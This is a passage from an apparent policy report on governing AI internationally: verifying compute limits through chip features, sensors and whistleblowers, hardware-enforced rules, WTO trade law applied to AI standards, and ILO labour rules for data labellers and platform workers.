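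4. Check that nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the task that inspectors do worst, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues describe six methods, or layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness | Cost or burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, code and data produced a result | Limited versions exist, but attackers can probably defeat them | Owners might have to replace millions of chips |
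| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Engineers still have to develop and test them | New devices in data centres; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips did more work than the operator declared | Technical problems remain unsolved | Sensors, and probably separate secure computers for the analysis |
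| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Ready to start | Relatively simple |
| Staff interviews | Lies or inconsistencies in what staff report | Inspectors in other fields already use them | Relatively simple |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and other violations | States already do this | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The technical methods would give the most detailed evidence, but they are not ready. The UK's AI Security Institute has used chip security features in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. The pilot worked, but both partners wanted it to succeed. Such features have a poor record against opponents. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture,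 so the affected chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps and sensors avoid some of this expense because data centres could add them to existing chips, but a device that monitors a rival's computers could also be used to spy on that rival. Each side would have to inspect the devices' design, watch their manufacture and take apart a random sample. The methods that rely on people could begin much sooner, but they might fail if only a few loyal employees knew about a violation.

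For now, a convention could check compliance through whistleblowers, interviews, satellite images and each country's own intelligence. These might well expose a secret training run with 50,000 chips and hundreds of staff, but they would do little to prove that a declared run stayed below a particular number of operations.

### Rules built into the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that would both prove and enforce compliance. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second, simpler processor that handled everything going in and out. The second processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact amount or the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

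The second processor could also block certain work. It might stop a training run above a set size unless the developer had a licence or the model had passed a test during training. Depending on the design, the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states voting together could set these rules.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might have to install new software every three months or stop working. A group of states could then agree on a new training limit on 1 January and have it installed on every chip with this requirement by early April. The fastest treaty procedures take about six months from the vote, and national authorities must then make companies comply. The states would need only one treaty, to settle who could change the rules and by what majority.

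The obvious objection is that this gives great power to whoever controls the updates. Under an ordinary treaty, a government that loses a vote can comply, object, leave or, as a last resort, break the rule and accept the consequences. If the rule is built into the chips, the country's data centres stop doing the forbidden work whatever its government decides. The group in control could also withhold the regular update from a country that had broken no rule, which would shut down its AI, including any systems its hospitals and banks relied on.

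Better design can reduce this danger. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design for inspection, and one of their options would permanently allow certain kinds of work, whatever rules come later. But each safeguard makes the system less flexible. If every major power had to approve a new rule, agreement might take years, even if the chips could be updated in three months.

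The technology is also some way off. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. The devices would have to resist attacks by the most capable intelligence agencies. The millions of chips already in use also lack these devices.

### What the United States and China might accept

The US and Chinese governments both use chips to put pressure on each other. They have little reason to fix common standards in a treaty, because that would limit their freedom to tighten or loosen controls, for example just before a summit. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Washington issued its November rule in the same week that Trump was due to visit China, and that officials prepared for a Chinese response.

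China also has reason to think its dependence on American chips is temporary. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the decision to sell H200s to China helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but does not appear to have slowed the country's push to make its own chips. A standard enforced through Nvidia and TSMC would achieve less as China makes more of its own chips.

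Export rules are therefore the least likely of the four standards to win agreement. Location features are not much more likely to win it, because their main use today is to enforce US restrictions on China. Beijing summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 to discuss American tracking plans and other alleged security risks in its chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The Chip Security Act states that it does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. That is unlikely to reassure a government that cannot inspect the chips' design. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence before they could connect.

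Reports of training runs have a better chance if companies send them only to their own government. Each country could then tell the others how many runs had crossed the threshold without naming the models, but nobody outside that country could check the number.

A register of data centres is probably the first standard that rivals could accept. It needs no new technology and reveals nothing about models, and most of the buildings are already visible in satellite images. Chinese companies would be reluctant to list smuggled chips, but the register could record a site's total capacity without naming the chips or their supplier. Some governments have a reason to start before the United States and China do. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, now face US licence requirements because of suspected chip diversion, and the US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions on countries that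 tolerate evasion. A reliable register would help them argue for easier access to chips, although the US rule does not promise easier access in return.

A register would not make any model safer on its own, but it would be more useful if chipmakers also reported how many chips they produced each year. If they had made 10 million advanced chips and the registers accounted for 9 million, inspectors would know that a hidden data centre could contain at most 1 million. The gap would not prove that anyone had cheated, since small sites would be exempt and some chips would be in storage or broken.

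## Standards for trade in AI products and services

A government that requires imported AI products to pass a safety test may have to defend that test under trade law, even if an AI convention recommends the test. Trade law therefore limits what a standard can require. But trade can also spread a standard, because companies will usually follow a rule they dislike to keep selling in a large market, and their own government may then adopt the same rule so that they have only one to follow.

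The WTO's rules matter most here because they already bind 166 members, including the United States and China.

### The duty to use international standards

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on products or on how companies make them. An example would be a law requiring medical scanners with built-in AI to pass an accuracy test. Such a law must treat imports no worse than domestic products and restrict trade no more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting national security or health.

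Where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, WTO members must use it "as a basis" for their regulations. If a regulation follows the standard and serves one of the objectives named in the agreement, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another member can try to prove otherwise. A convention's test could therefore influence countries outside the convention. If India stayed out, it would not have to regulate AI scanners, but if it chose to, it would have to start from the convention's test or justify a different one.

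The duty has two main exceptions. A member can depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for its objective, for instance because of its climate or a basic technological problem. Developing countries need not use standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

Countries with strict rules can also use the first exception. In a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, Mexico argued that the United States should have followed an international standard. *Tuna–Dolphin II*, a legal and economic analysis of the case, explains that the panel that first heard the case disagreed because the standard did not serve the American aim of sparing dolphins the stress and trauma of a particular fishing method. A government could similarly argue that a convention's test misses a danger the government wants to prevent.

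The agreement suits regularly updated standards in some ways. Members may not keep a regulation once the reasons for it have gone, and where appropriate they must regulate a product's performance instead of its design. A member that follows the international standard can skip the notice and comment period it would otherwise owe other members. But it must still give foreign producers reasonable time to adapt, which WTO ministers decided in 2001 should normally be at least six months. Only urgent problems justify less. If a convention revised its test every year, exporters could spend six months of each year preparing for a version that would be replaced six months later.

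### Which standards count as international

The WTO agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In *United States – Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna* (2012), the WTO Appellate Body applied this definition and rejected Mexico's standard because it came from a dolphin conservation treaty that new countries could join only by invitation. IELP Blog's *Tuna* (2012) lists other qualities that the judges look for, including transparency, impartiality, consensus and attention to the concerns of developing countries.

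The Council of Europe's AI convention would probably not meet this requirement, since countries that did not help to negotiate it can join only by invitation. Neither would a test written by the nine governments behind the Paris Declaration, unless they opened their group to everyone. A UN convention open to all states would come much closer to meeting it. Taiwan and Hong Kong are separate WTO members that could not normally join such a convention, but this may not matter much. In a 2002 dispute over sardines, WTO judges relied on a standard from the UN's food standards body, which Taiwan cannot join either.

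A compulsory annex to a convention might not qualify as a standard, because the agreement defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory". Drafters could avoid this problem by publishing the test as a voluntary document and requiring parties to use it in a separate article of the convention. The test would then be an international standard for non-parties, while parties would also have a treaty obligation to use it. Adopting the test by majority vote need not disqualify it, because the agreement also covers documents adopted without consensus.

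All this matters less than it did in 2012. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now often prevent a final ruling by appealing.

### AI sold as a service

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade excludes services, but companies sell much of their AI as a service. A hospital that buys a scanner with built-in AI is buying a product, but if it sends its scans to a model in another country, it is buying a service. The same model could therefore come under two sets of trade rules.

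The General Agreement on Trade in Services leaves governments more freedom than WTO rules on goods do. Each WTO member lists the sectors it opens to foreign companies and the conditions it sets. In other sectors it can favour its own companies, though it generally may not favour one foreign country over another. Members also have no general duty to base their rules on international standards, though WTO judges must take account of those standards when they examine some kinds of licensing and technical rules.

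Most of these lists of commitments date from the 1990s and mention services such as data processing, so it is debatable whether they cover chatbots. Old commitments can cover more than governments intended. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that a US commitment on recreational services covered online gambling, which the United States said it had never meant to include.

Drafters of an AI convention could write one test for a system, whether a company sells it as a product or as a service. However, a government that adopted the test would benefit from the presumption in its favour only for products. For services, it might need to rely on the exceptions for public order, health and security.

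### Source-code clauses and model audits

Many newer trade agreements bar governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Companies wanted these clauses because they feared governments would pass the code to local competitors.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, has one of the broadest bans on requiring companies to disclose source code. A government may not require "the transfer of, or access to" source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by someone in another member country. A regulator or court can still demand the code or algorithms for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if it protects them from unauthorised disclosure.

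Whether a mandatory audit would breach the clause depends on what the auditor needs to see.

| Condition for selling a model | Likely position under the USMCA clause |
|---|---|
| The regulator tests the model by putting questions to it | Allowed, because the company hands over no code |
| The regulator examines the model's trained parameters | Unclear, because parameters are numbers produced by training, not instructions that a programmer wrote |
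| The regulator inspects the training code of one model it is investigating | Allowed under the exception |
| The regulator inspects the training code of every model before release | Disputed, because the exception requires a "specific" inspection |
| A private auditor inspects the training code | Probably a breach, because the exception names only regulators and courts |

Most of the tests discussed for an AI convention, such as a test of hacking ability, belong in the first row. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let accredited private firms check developers. If those firms needed to read the code, the last row would be a problem for the treaty, but a government could still invoke the trade agreement's general exceptions for health and security.

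The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, has a narrower ban that covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software for critical infrastructure. But it has no exception for inspections by regulators, so its members are less certain whether they can require the code of a popular chatbot for an audit.

Governments could state in the AI convention that an audit under the convention does not breach any trade agreement between its parties. This provision would not bind countries outside the convention, which could still complain on behalf of their companies.

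### The e-commerce agreement and the March 2026 conference

Governments have recently found it hard to agree on digital trade even when AI safety was not at issue. Since 1998, WTO members had repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software, films and digitally delivered services. Ministers were due to renew it again when they met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, but it expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

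Accounts differ on who was responsible. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) puts more of the blame on Washington, which first wanted a permanent extension and then rejected Brazil's offer of about two years. IISD explains that the failure also held up a WTO reform plan, whose adoption depended on a deal on digital duties. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the council met for two days in October and again made no decision on the lapsed promise.

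WTO members are no longer bound by a common promise not to charge duties on AI software delivered electronically across borders. A group that now has 67 members decided in Yaoundé to apply its own Agreement on Electronic Commerce on an interim basis. The World Economic Forum, which counted 66 members, estimates that they account for about 70 percent of world trade. The agreement bans duties on electronic transmissions between members and covers consumer protection, electronic payments and data protection. It has no source-code clause. The United States withdrew its support for such a clause in 2023, partly to leave room for domestic regulation.

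The e-commerce agreement is still outside the WTO's formal rules because every member must consent to adding it. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate in July over whether the agreement's participants could use WTO staff and have the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, receive ratifications. Pakistan said it objected only to the use of WTO institutions without members' consent, not to the agreement's content. China and Singapore defended the arrangement. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that in October the United States again criticised Okonjo-Iweala for accepting the agreement for deposit, and the EU defended her.

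Ratification is moving slowly in some countries. Switzerland opened a national consultation in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*).

Supporters of AI trade standards can take some encouragement from the 40 percent of WTO members that went ahead without the rest. But if objections can keep an agreement on electronic payments out of the WTO's rules for years, rules on testing frontier models are unlikely to get in. A protocol under a separate AI convention would not need the consent of countries that stayed out of it.

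### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan for using trade to spread AI standards comes from 2023. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. One of their co-authors, José Jaime Villalobos, later co-wrote the case for a hybrid framework convention. The scheme has four steps:

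1. **Standards.** The organisation sets minimum rules for national oversight. It might require countries to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. **Certification.** It checks whether a country has put the rules into law and can enforce them.
3. **Import limits.** Members ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
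4. **Export limits.** Members can also refuse to sell AI models and advanced chips to uncertified countries.

National regulators would inspect the companies, so international officials would have less access to company secrets. Trager and colleagues expect the organisation to revise its standards regularly.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade limits a condition of certification. Governments usually hesitate to punish one another for breaking an agreement, since each would prefer another to bear the cost. Under this rule, a country that kept buying from uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate. The weakness, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that one large market could leave and take others with it.

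Aviation and finance already have versions of this system. The United States can bar a foreign country's airlines if that country's aviation authority falls below international standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This is good evidence that listing countries changes their laws, but much weaker evidence that it reduces crime, because money laundering is hard to measure.

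Trager and colleagues think their scheme would probably survive a challenge at the WTO. Judges would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. The last factor is the hardest for the scheme to satisfy, because governments could certify individual companies instead. A careful developer in an uncertified country would then not lose its customers because of its government's failings.

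In 1998, WTO judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that Washington had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The ban required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, and it covered even shrimp from boats that used the same turtle-saving equipment as American ones. In 2001, the judges accepted a revised version that allowed different programmes of comparable effectiveness. An AI scheme would be legally safer if it likewise judged countries' programmes by their results and let individual companies in uncertified countries apply for an exemption.

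### Comparison with the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with outsiders are the usual precedent for plans like this one.

| | Montreal Protocol | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the limits | States outside the protocol, unless the parties find that they comply with it anyway | Any country without a certificate |
| The item itself | Import ban on the main listed chemicals from 1990 | Import ban on AI from uncertified countries |
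| Products that contain it | Import ban on listed products, such as refrigerators | Import ban on products with such AI inside |
| Products made with it | No ban, because the parties concluded in 1993 that it was not practical | Import ban on goods whose supply chains include such AI |
| Exports to outsiders | Ban on exporting the main listed chemicals from 1993 | Optional limits on AI models and chips |

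In the fourth row, the AI plan goes further than the ozone treaty did. Manufacturers used ozone-destroying solvents to clean circuit boards, but the finished boards contained none, so customs officers had nothing to test for. AI leaves even less trace, since a car part designed with help from a model in an uncertified country would look like any other. Members could ask importers for signed declarations, but few car makers know which models their suppliers' staff use. A workable ban would probably have to be limited to AI models, online AI services and products that contain AI.

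Dependence on suppliers is a bigger difference. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty risked losing access to chemicals they needed, because most large producers were in it. The largest producers of AI are the United States and China, and neither has shown any wish to join a scheme like this. If the United States stayed out, members that kept to their rules would have to give up ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They would also risk retaliation. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

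Trade limits would do little to bring in the United States or China at first. They could help bring in smaller producers, or keep countries in the scheme once both powers had joined. Until then, a large market such as the EU has more influence when it requires each company to meet its rules, because a company can comply even if its government refuses.

### One medical product in three markets

Trade standards can save exporters money through mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's conformity assessment, the testing or certification that shows a product meets a standard. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already requires members to accept foreign results "whenever possible", if they trust those results to be as reliable as their own, and encourages them to negotiate recognition agreements.

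Suppose a company makes a program that looks for lung cancer in chest scans and wants to sell it in three markets. An audit of the company costs $100,000, a test of the program on thousands of scans costs $300,000, and each regulator charges $50,000 to review the file. When a regulator revises its test, the company must repeat the test and the review, but not the audit. These figures are invented, but they show which arrangement saves the most money.

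| Arrangement | Cost of entering all three markets | Cost each time all three revise their tests | Total over five years with four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | $1.35 million | $1.05 million | $5.55 million |
| Mutual recognition, but three different tests | $1.15 million | $1.05 million | $5.35 million |
| Mutual recognition and one common test | $550,000 | $450,000 | $2.35 million |

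Mutual recognition alone saves the company less than 4 percent over five years, because one laboratory can do all the work but still has to run three different tests. With a common test, the company saves 58 percent. Even then, the frequent revisions cost more than three times as much as entering the markets. If the countries revised the common test twice in five years instead of four times, the total would fall to $1.45 million.

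Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already accept a single audit of a medical device maker's quality system, but each still decides whether to approve the product. Separate decisions can make sense for AI, because a program that works well on scans from Toronto may do worse in São Paulo, where patients and equipment differ. A common test could allow for this by requiring scans from several regions.

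Recognition can also lapse when rules change. The EU and Switzerland accepted each other's certificates for medical devices until 26 May 2021, when new EU rules took effect. The EU declined to update the recognition agreement because of a wider dispute over its relations with Switzerland, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU to keep selling there. A convention that revised its tests every year would let governments apply this kind of pressure at each revision, unless recognition carried over automatically to the new version.

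### Protectionism and poorer exporters

Critics of trade-linked standards fear that rich countries would use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors. Companies from those countries would help write the tests and would already meet them when they took effect. Fixed costs also hurt small firms most. A Kenyan start-up with $2 million in annual sales would spend more than a quarter of that to enter the three markets in the example, even under the cheapest arrangement.

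Certifying whole countries could make this worse, because governments with few AI specialists would struggle to qualify. The Financial Action Task Force's list of countries under increased monitoring shows the risk of judging a country as a whole. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimates that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. That loss may push a government to reform, but it also harms businesses that did nothing wrong.

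Supporters reasonably answer concerns about cost by pointing out that, without common standards, poorer exporters face separate rules in Europe, China and elsewhere. Trager and colleagues also propose that the international organisation monitor companies for governments that ask for help, so that small countries would not need their own inspectors. The WTO agreement requires technical assistance for developing countries and allows its committee to grant them temporary exceptions. These promises would be more convincing if countries were guaranteed to keep their market access until they received the help.

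Supporters of these standards have a weaker answer on protectionism. WTO rules forbid disguised restrictions on trade, but a case takes years, by which time a start-up may have closed, and a losing government may be able to block the ruling. It would help more to restrict trade only in frontier models, which almost no poor country exports, and to exempt farming apps and customer-service software.

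Another option is to give developing countries longer deadlines, as the ozone treaty does. Ten extra years would do little harm for a program that advises farmers on when to plant. But the delay would defeat the purpose of testing a frontier model, because its developer could move to an exempt country and sell from there for a decade.

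## Standards for labour

AI affects three groups of workers who need different rules: people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, people managed or monitored by software, and people who lose their jobs to AI. A data labeller in Kenya mainly needs fair pay and protection from harmful material. A courier whose app has suspended their account needs to know why, and a dismissed call-centre worker needs an income.

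In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted a treaty that covers some data workers and some people managed by algorithms. The treaty has no rules on jobs lost to AI and no quick procedure for updates, although the ILO considered one.

### Data labellers and content moderators

AI companies need people to label images, rate chatbots' answers and sort violent or sexual material so that models learn to avoid it. They often buy this work from contractors in countries with lower wages, and the contractor usually remains legally responsible for the workers. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for work by Kenyan labellers, who took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also covered overheads and supervisors.

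Some data workers in richer countries are also poorly paid. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The workers earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 hours a week, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The sample was small and not random, so the survey shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

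The medical evidence has a similar weakness. In reports filed with a Kenyan court in December 2024, a hospital's head of mental health diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. All of them were suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and a contractor, so they were probably in worse health than the average moderator. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal had ruled that Meta could face trial there, although the contractor had employed the moderators.

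A standard for data work could require companies to pay for time spent waiting for tasks, limit daily exposure to violent material, and provide counselling that continues after a contract ends. It could also make AI companies name their suppliers. Little of this would need frequent revision, because new models do not change how much disturbing material people can tolerate.

### Workers managed by algorithms

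Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks, set schedules, monitor workers or make decisions about their pay and jobs. It first attracted attention on delivery and taxi apps, but many ordinary employers now use it. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 percent of managers surveyed worked in firms with at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the European countries. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about their trustworthiness.

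These figures are good evidence that the tools are widespread, but weaker evidence of harm. The OECD surveyed managers, not workers, and a firm could count as a user even if its software only monitored working time.

A platform can change how its software calculates pay in dozens of countries at once, and its contracts may require workers to bring claims under foreign law. A standard could require companies to tell workers about the software that manages them, explain its decisions and let a person reverse them. These duties would stay relevant as the technology changes, since a worker needs an explanation whether the decision came from a simple formula or a frontier model.

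### How the ILO makes rules

The ILO issues Conventions, which are treaties, and Recommendations, which are non-binding guidance. Both need the approval of the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the ILO's 187 member states. Each country sends four delegates: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. The delegates vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. A Convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

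The ILO usually negotiates a new convention at two yearly conferences, with rounds of written comments before and between them. ILO's *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy* gives the timetable for its rules on platform work, the work that people find through apps and websites:

1. **March 2023:** the ILO's Governing Body puts the subject on the agenda.
2. **January 2024:** the ILO's staff publish a survey of national laws and a questionnaire.
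3. **June 2025:** a conference committee holds the first negotiation.
4. **August 2025:** the staff send out a draft for comment, and revise it by March 2026.
5. **June 2026:** the committee negotiates again and the conference votes.

That took three years and three months, about as long as developing an ISO standard takes. National governments moved faster. The ILO estimated fewer than 30 laws specifically on platform work in 2024, and now counts more than 80.

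Unlike most treaties, a newly adopted ILO convention also obliges every member state to act. Each government must put the convention before its parliament or other competent authority within 18 months at most, even if the government voted against it. The authority is free to reject it.

### The platform work negotiations

In 2025 the main dispute was over whether the rules should be binding. Unions wanted a convention and employers wanted only a Recommendation. The committee voted 1,480 to 1,064 for a convention supplemented by a Recommendation, according to *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025) by CICOPA, a federation of co-operatives. (ILO committees weight votes to give governments, employers and workers equal power, so the totals exceed the number of people voting.) The dispute took up much of the committee's time. The committee covered only about 15 percent of the text that year,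 according to *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025) by the World Employment Confederation, the lobby group for private employment agencies.

The conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (Convention No. 193) on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Bot Populi, a publication on technology and social justice, reports that the United States and New Zealand governments voted against it and that fourteen governments abstained, including those of Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. If both government delegates from each of these countries took part in the vote, at most a dozen employer and worker delegates opposed the text or abstained. Employers had fought a binding treaty a year earlier but presumably found the final version acceptable.

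Three articles of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deal directly with automated systems:

- **Article 13:** platforms must tell workers, before they start, if software monitors or evaluates them or generates decisions about their work. They must also say how far it affects working conditions and access to work. Workers' representatives must receive the same information.
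- **Article 14:** governments must take "appropriate measures" to ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly and consistently with fundamental rights at work, such as the right to bargain collectively.
- **Article 15:** workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can also ask for a review if a decision withholds pay, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both.

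If an app halves the number of deliveries it offers a courier, the courier could ask for an explanation but might have no right to a review, because the app has not suspended the account. Even if it had, lawyers could still argue over what a review must involve. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. Bot Populi warns that, on a narrow reading, someone could simply approve the software's decision. De Stefano, a labour law professor, assisted the workers' side in the talks, which may explain the more generous reading.

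They also disagree about Article 15, which tells governments to take account of whether a worker is an employee or self-employed. De Stefano thinks this lets governments adapt the rights of self-employed workers but not deny them those rights. Bot Populi is less sure. This matters because most platform workers are self-employed. The negotiating record does little to resolve the disagreement, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed on Articles 14 and 15 in private.

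The planned Recommendation would have filled in some of this detail, but the committee ran out of time to finish it. That mattered because the ILO's staff had moved several protections from the draft convention to the draft Recommendation. In Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026), published a month before the vote, campaign groups objected that the move would make those protections non-binding. The protections included explicit rules against surveillance of workers' communications and monitoring of their union activity. The convention as adopted has only a general rule that platforms may not process personal data in ways incompatible with workers' rights. It also does not require the independent audits of algorithms that the groups wanted, and it tells governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive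 information.

Convention No. 193 takes effect twelve months after two countries have ratified it, so June 2027 was the earliest possible date from the start.

### The quick amendment procedure that employers opposed

The ILO could have made the convention easier to update. Its *Questionnaire* asked governments in 2024 whether to include "a simplified and accelerated procedure" for amending specific provisions as technology, regulation and business practice changed. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC, 2025) supported the idea and suggested that a meeting of governments, employers and workers could propose changes, which the Governing Body would consider putting on the conference's agenda.

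Employers' groups disagreed. One respondent to the questionnaire, who took the employers' side throughout, rejected the procedure on the grounds that the topic was already complex and the ILO's supervisory system could identify outdated rules. The World Employment Confederation said frequent revision was among the provisions employers tried to avoid, because it could create uncertainty for businesses.

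The final text of the convention has no quick procedure for revising it. The Governing Body reviews the convention when it thinks a review is necessary, and any revision would be a new convention that countries would have to ratify separately.

### The Maritime Labour Convention

The ILO already had a model for faster updates in its treaty on seafarers' working conditions. Delegates designed the ILO's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006, as amended (MLC, 2006)* (2006) to be "readily update-able". General rights and principles are in its articles and regulations, which change only through ratification. The details are in a Code, which has binding standards and non-binding guidelines and a quicker procedure of its own. Article XV, which acts.co.za reprints with South African shipping law, sets out that procedure:

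1. **Proposal.** A government can propose a change if at least five ratifying governments support it, or if the shipowners' or seafarers' group does. Either group can also make its own proposal.
2. **Comment.** ILO members normally have six months to respond.
3. **Committee vote.** Two-thirds of a special committee of governments, shipowners and seafarers must vote in favour. The majority must include at least half the voting power of each of the three.
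4. **Conference vote.** The next International Labour Conference must approve the change by two-thirds.
5. **Time to object.** Ratifying countries normally have two years. The change fails only if more than 40 percent of them object and their ships make up at least 40 percent of those countries' combined tonnage, as Wagner, in *Regulatory protection for seafarers*, explains.
6. **Legal force.** Six months later, the change binds every ratifying country that did not object.

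This is a form of tacit acceptance, with workers and employers added. It has produced five sets of changes since 2006.

| Approved | Main changes | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insurance or other financial security for abandoned crews and for claims over death or disability | January 2017 |
| 2016 | Easier renewal of ships' labour certificates; guidance on harassment and bullying | January 2019 |
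| 2018 | Wages continue while pirates hold a seafarer captive | December 2020 |
| 2022 | Eight changes, including free drinking water and better internet access | December 2024 |
| 2025 | Stronger rights to shore leave and repatriation; better protection against harassment | Expected December 2027 |

The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention has been amended every two to four years, and its committee next meets in April 2028, according to The Maritime Executive's *Seafarers Win Critical Updates to ILO's Maritime Labour Convention*. This is the closest thing to a regular update cycle in international labour law. Each amendment took about two and a half years from approval to legal force, which would be acceptable for a limit on moderators' hours but too slow for a list of banned monitoring tools. The convention itself took more than seven years to enter into force.

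Shipowners had reasons to accept the procedure. Their group can block any change in the committee and can propose its own, as it did with the 2016 change to certificates, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's *ICS Co-ordinates Maritime Employers at Important ILO Meeting* (2016). Shipowners who treat their crews well also gain when port inspectors apply the rules to every foreign ship, including those from countries outside the treaty, because competitors cannot save money by mistreating their crews.

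An AI labour code could copy the veto for employers, which might reduce their opposition. The inspections would be much harder to copy, because an inspector can board a ship and ask the crew when they were last paid, but nobody can tell from a finished model who labelled its data.

### Whether the ILO or an AI convention should make the rules

Supporters of the ILO argue that it should write labour rules because it has the mandate to do so. Bot Populi notes that the ILO is the only multilateral institution that gives workers and employers a formal role in making law. Governments that ratify its conventions must also report regularly on how they apply them. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a weak precedent for setting labour rules outside the ILO, because it mentions employment only in its preamble and governments kept campaign groups out of the drafting.

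The case for an AI convention is that it could apply to the companies that order data labelling and content moderation. Human Rights Watch notes that Convention No. 193 covers this work only when it comes through a platform. Staff in a contractor's office might not count as platform workers.

Suppose a Californian AI company orders labelled data from a platform in Kenya that uses a local subcontractor. If Kenya had ratified the convention, it would have to divide responsibility between the platform and the subcontractor. As a customer, the Californian company would owe the workers nothing under the convention, even though the price it paid and the deadline it set largely determined their pay and hours.

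An AI convention could require its parties to make AI developers publish a list of their suppliers and check working conditions throughout the supply chain. *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez et al., 2024) suggests studying a similar "chain of responsibility" for harm that AI systems cause.

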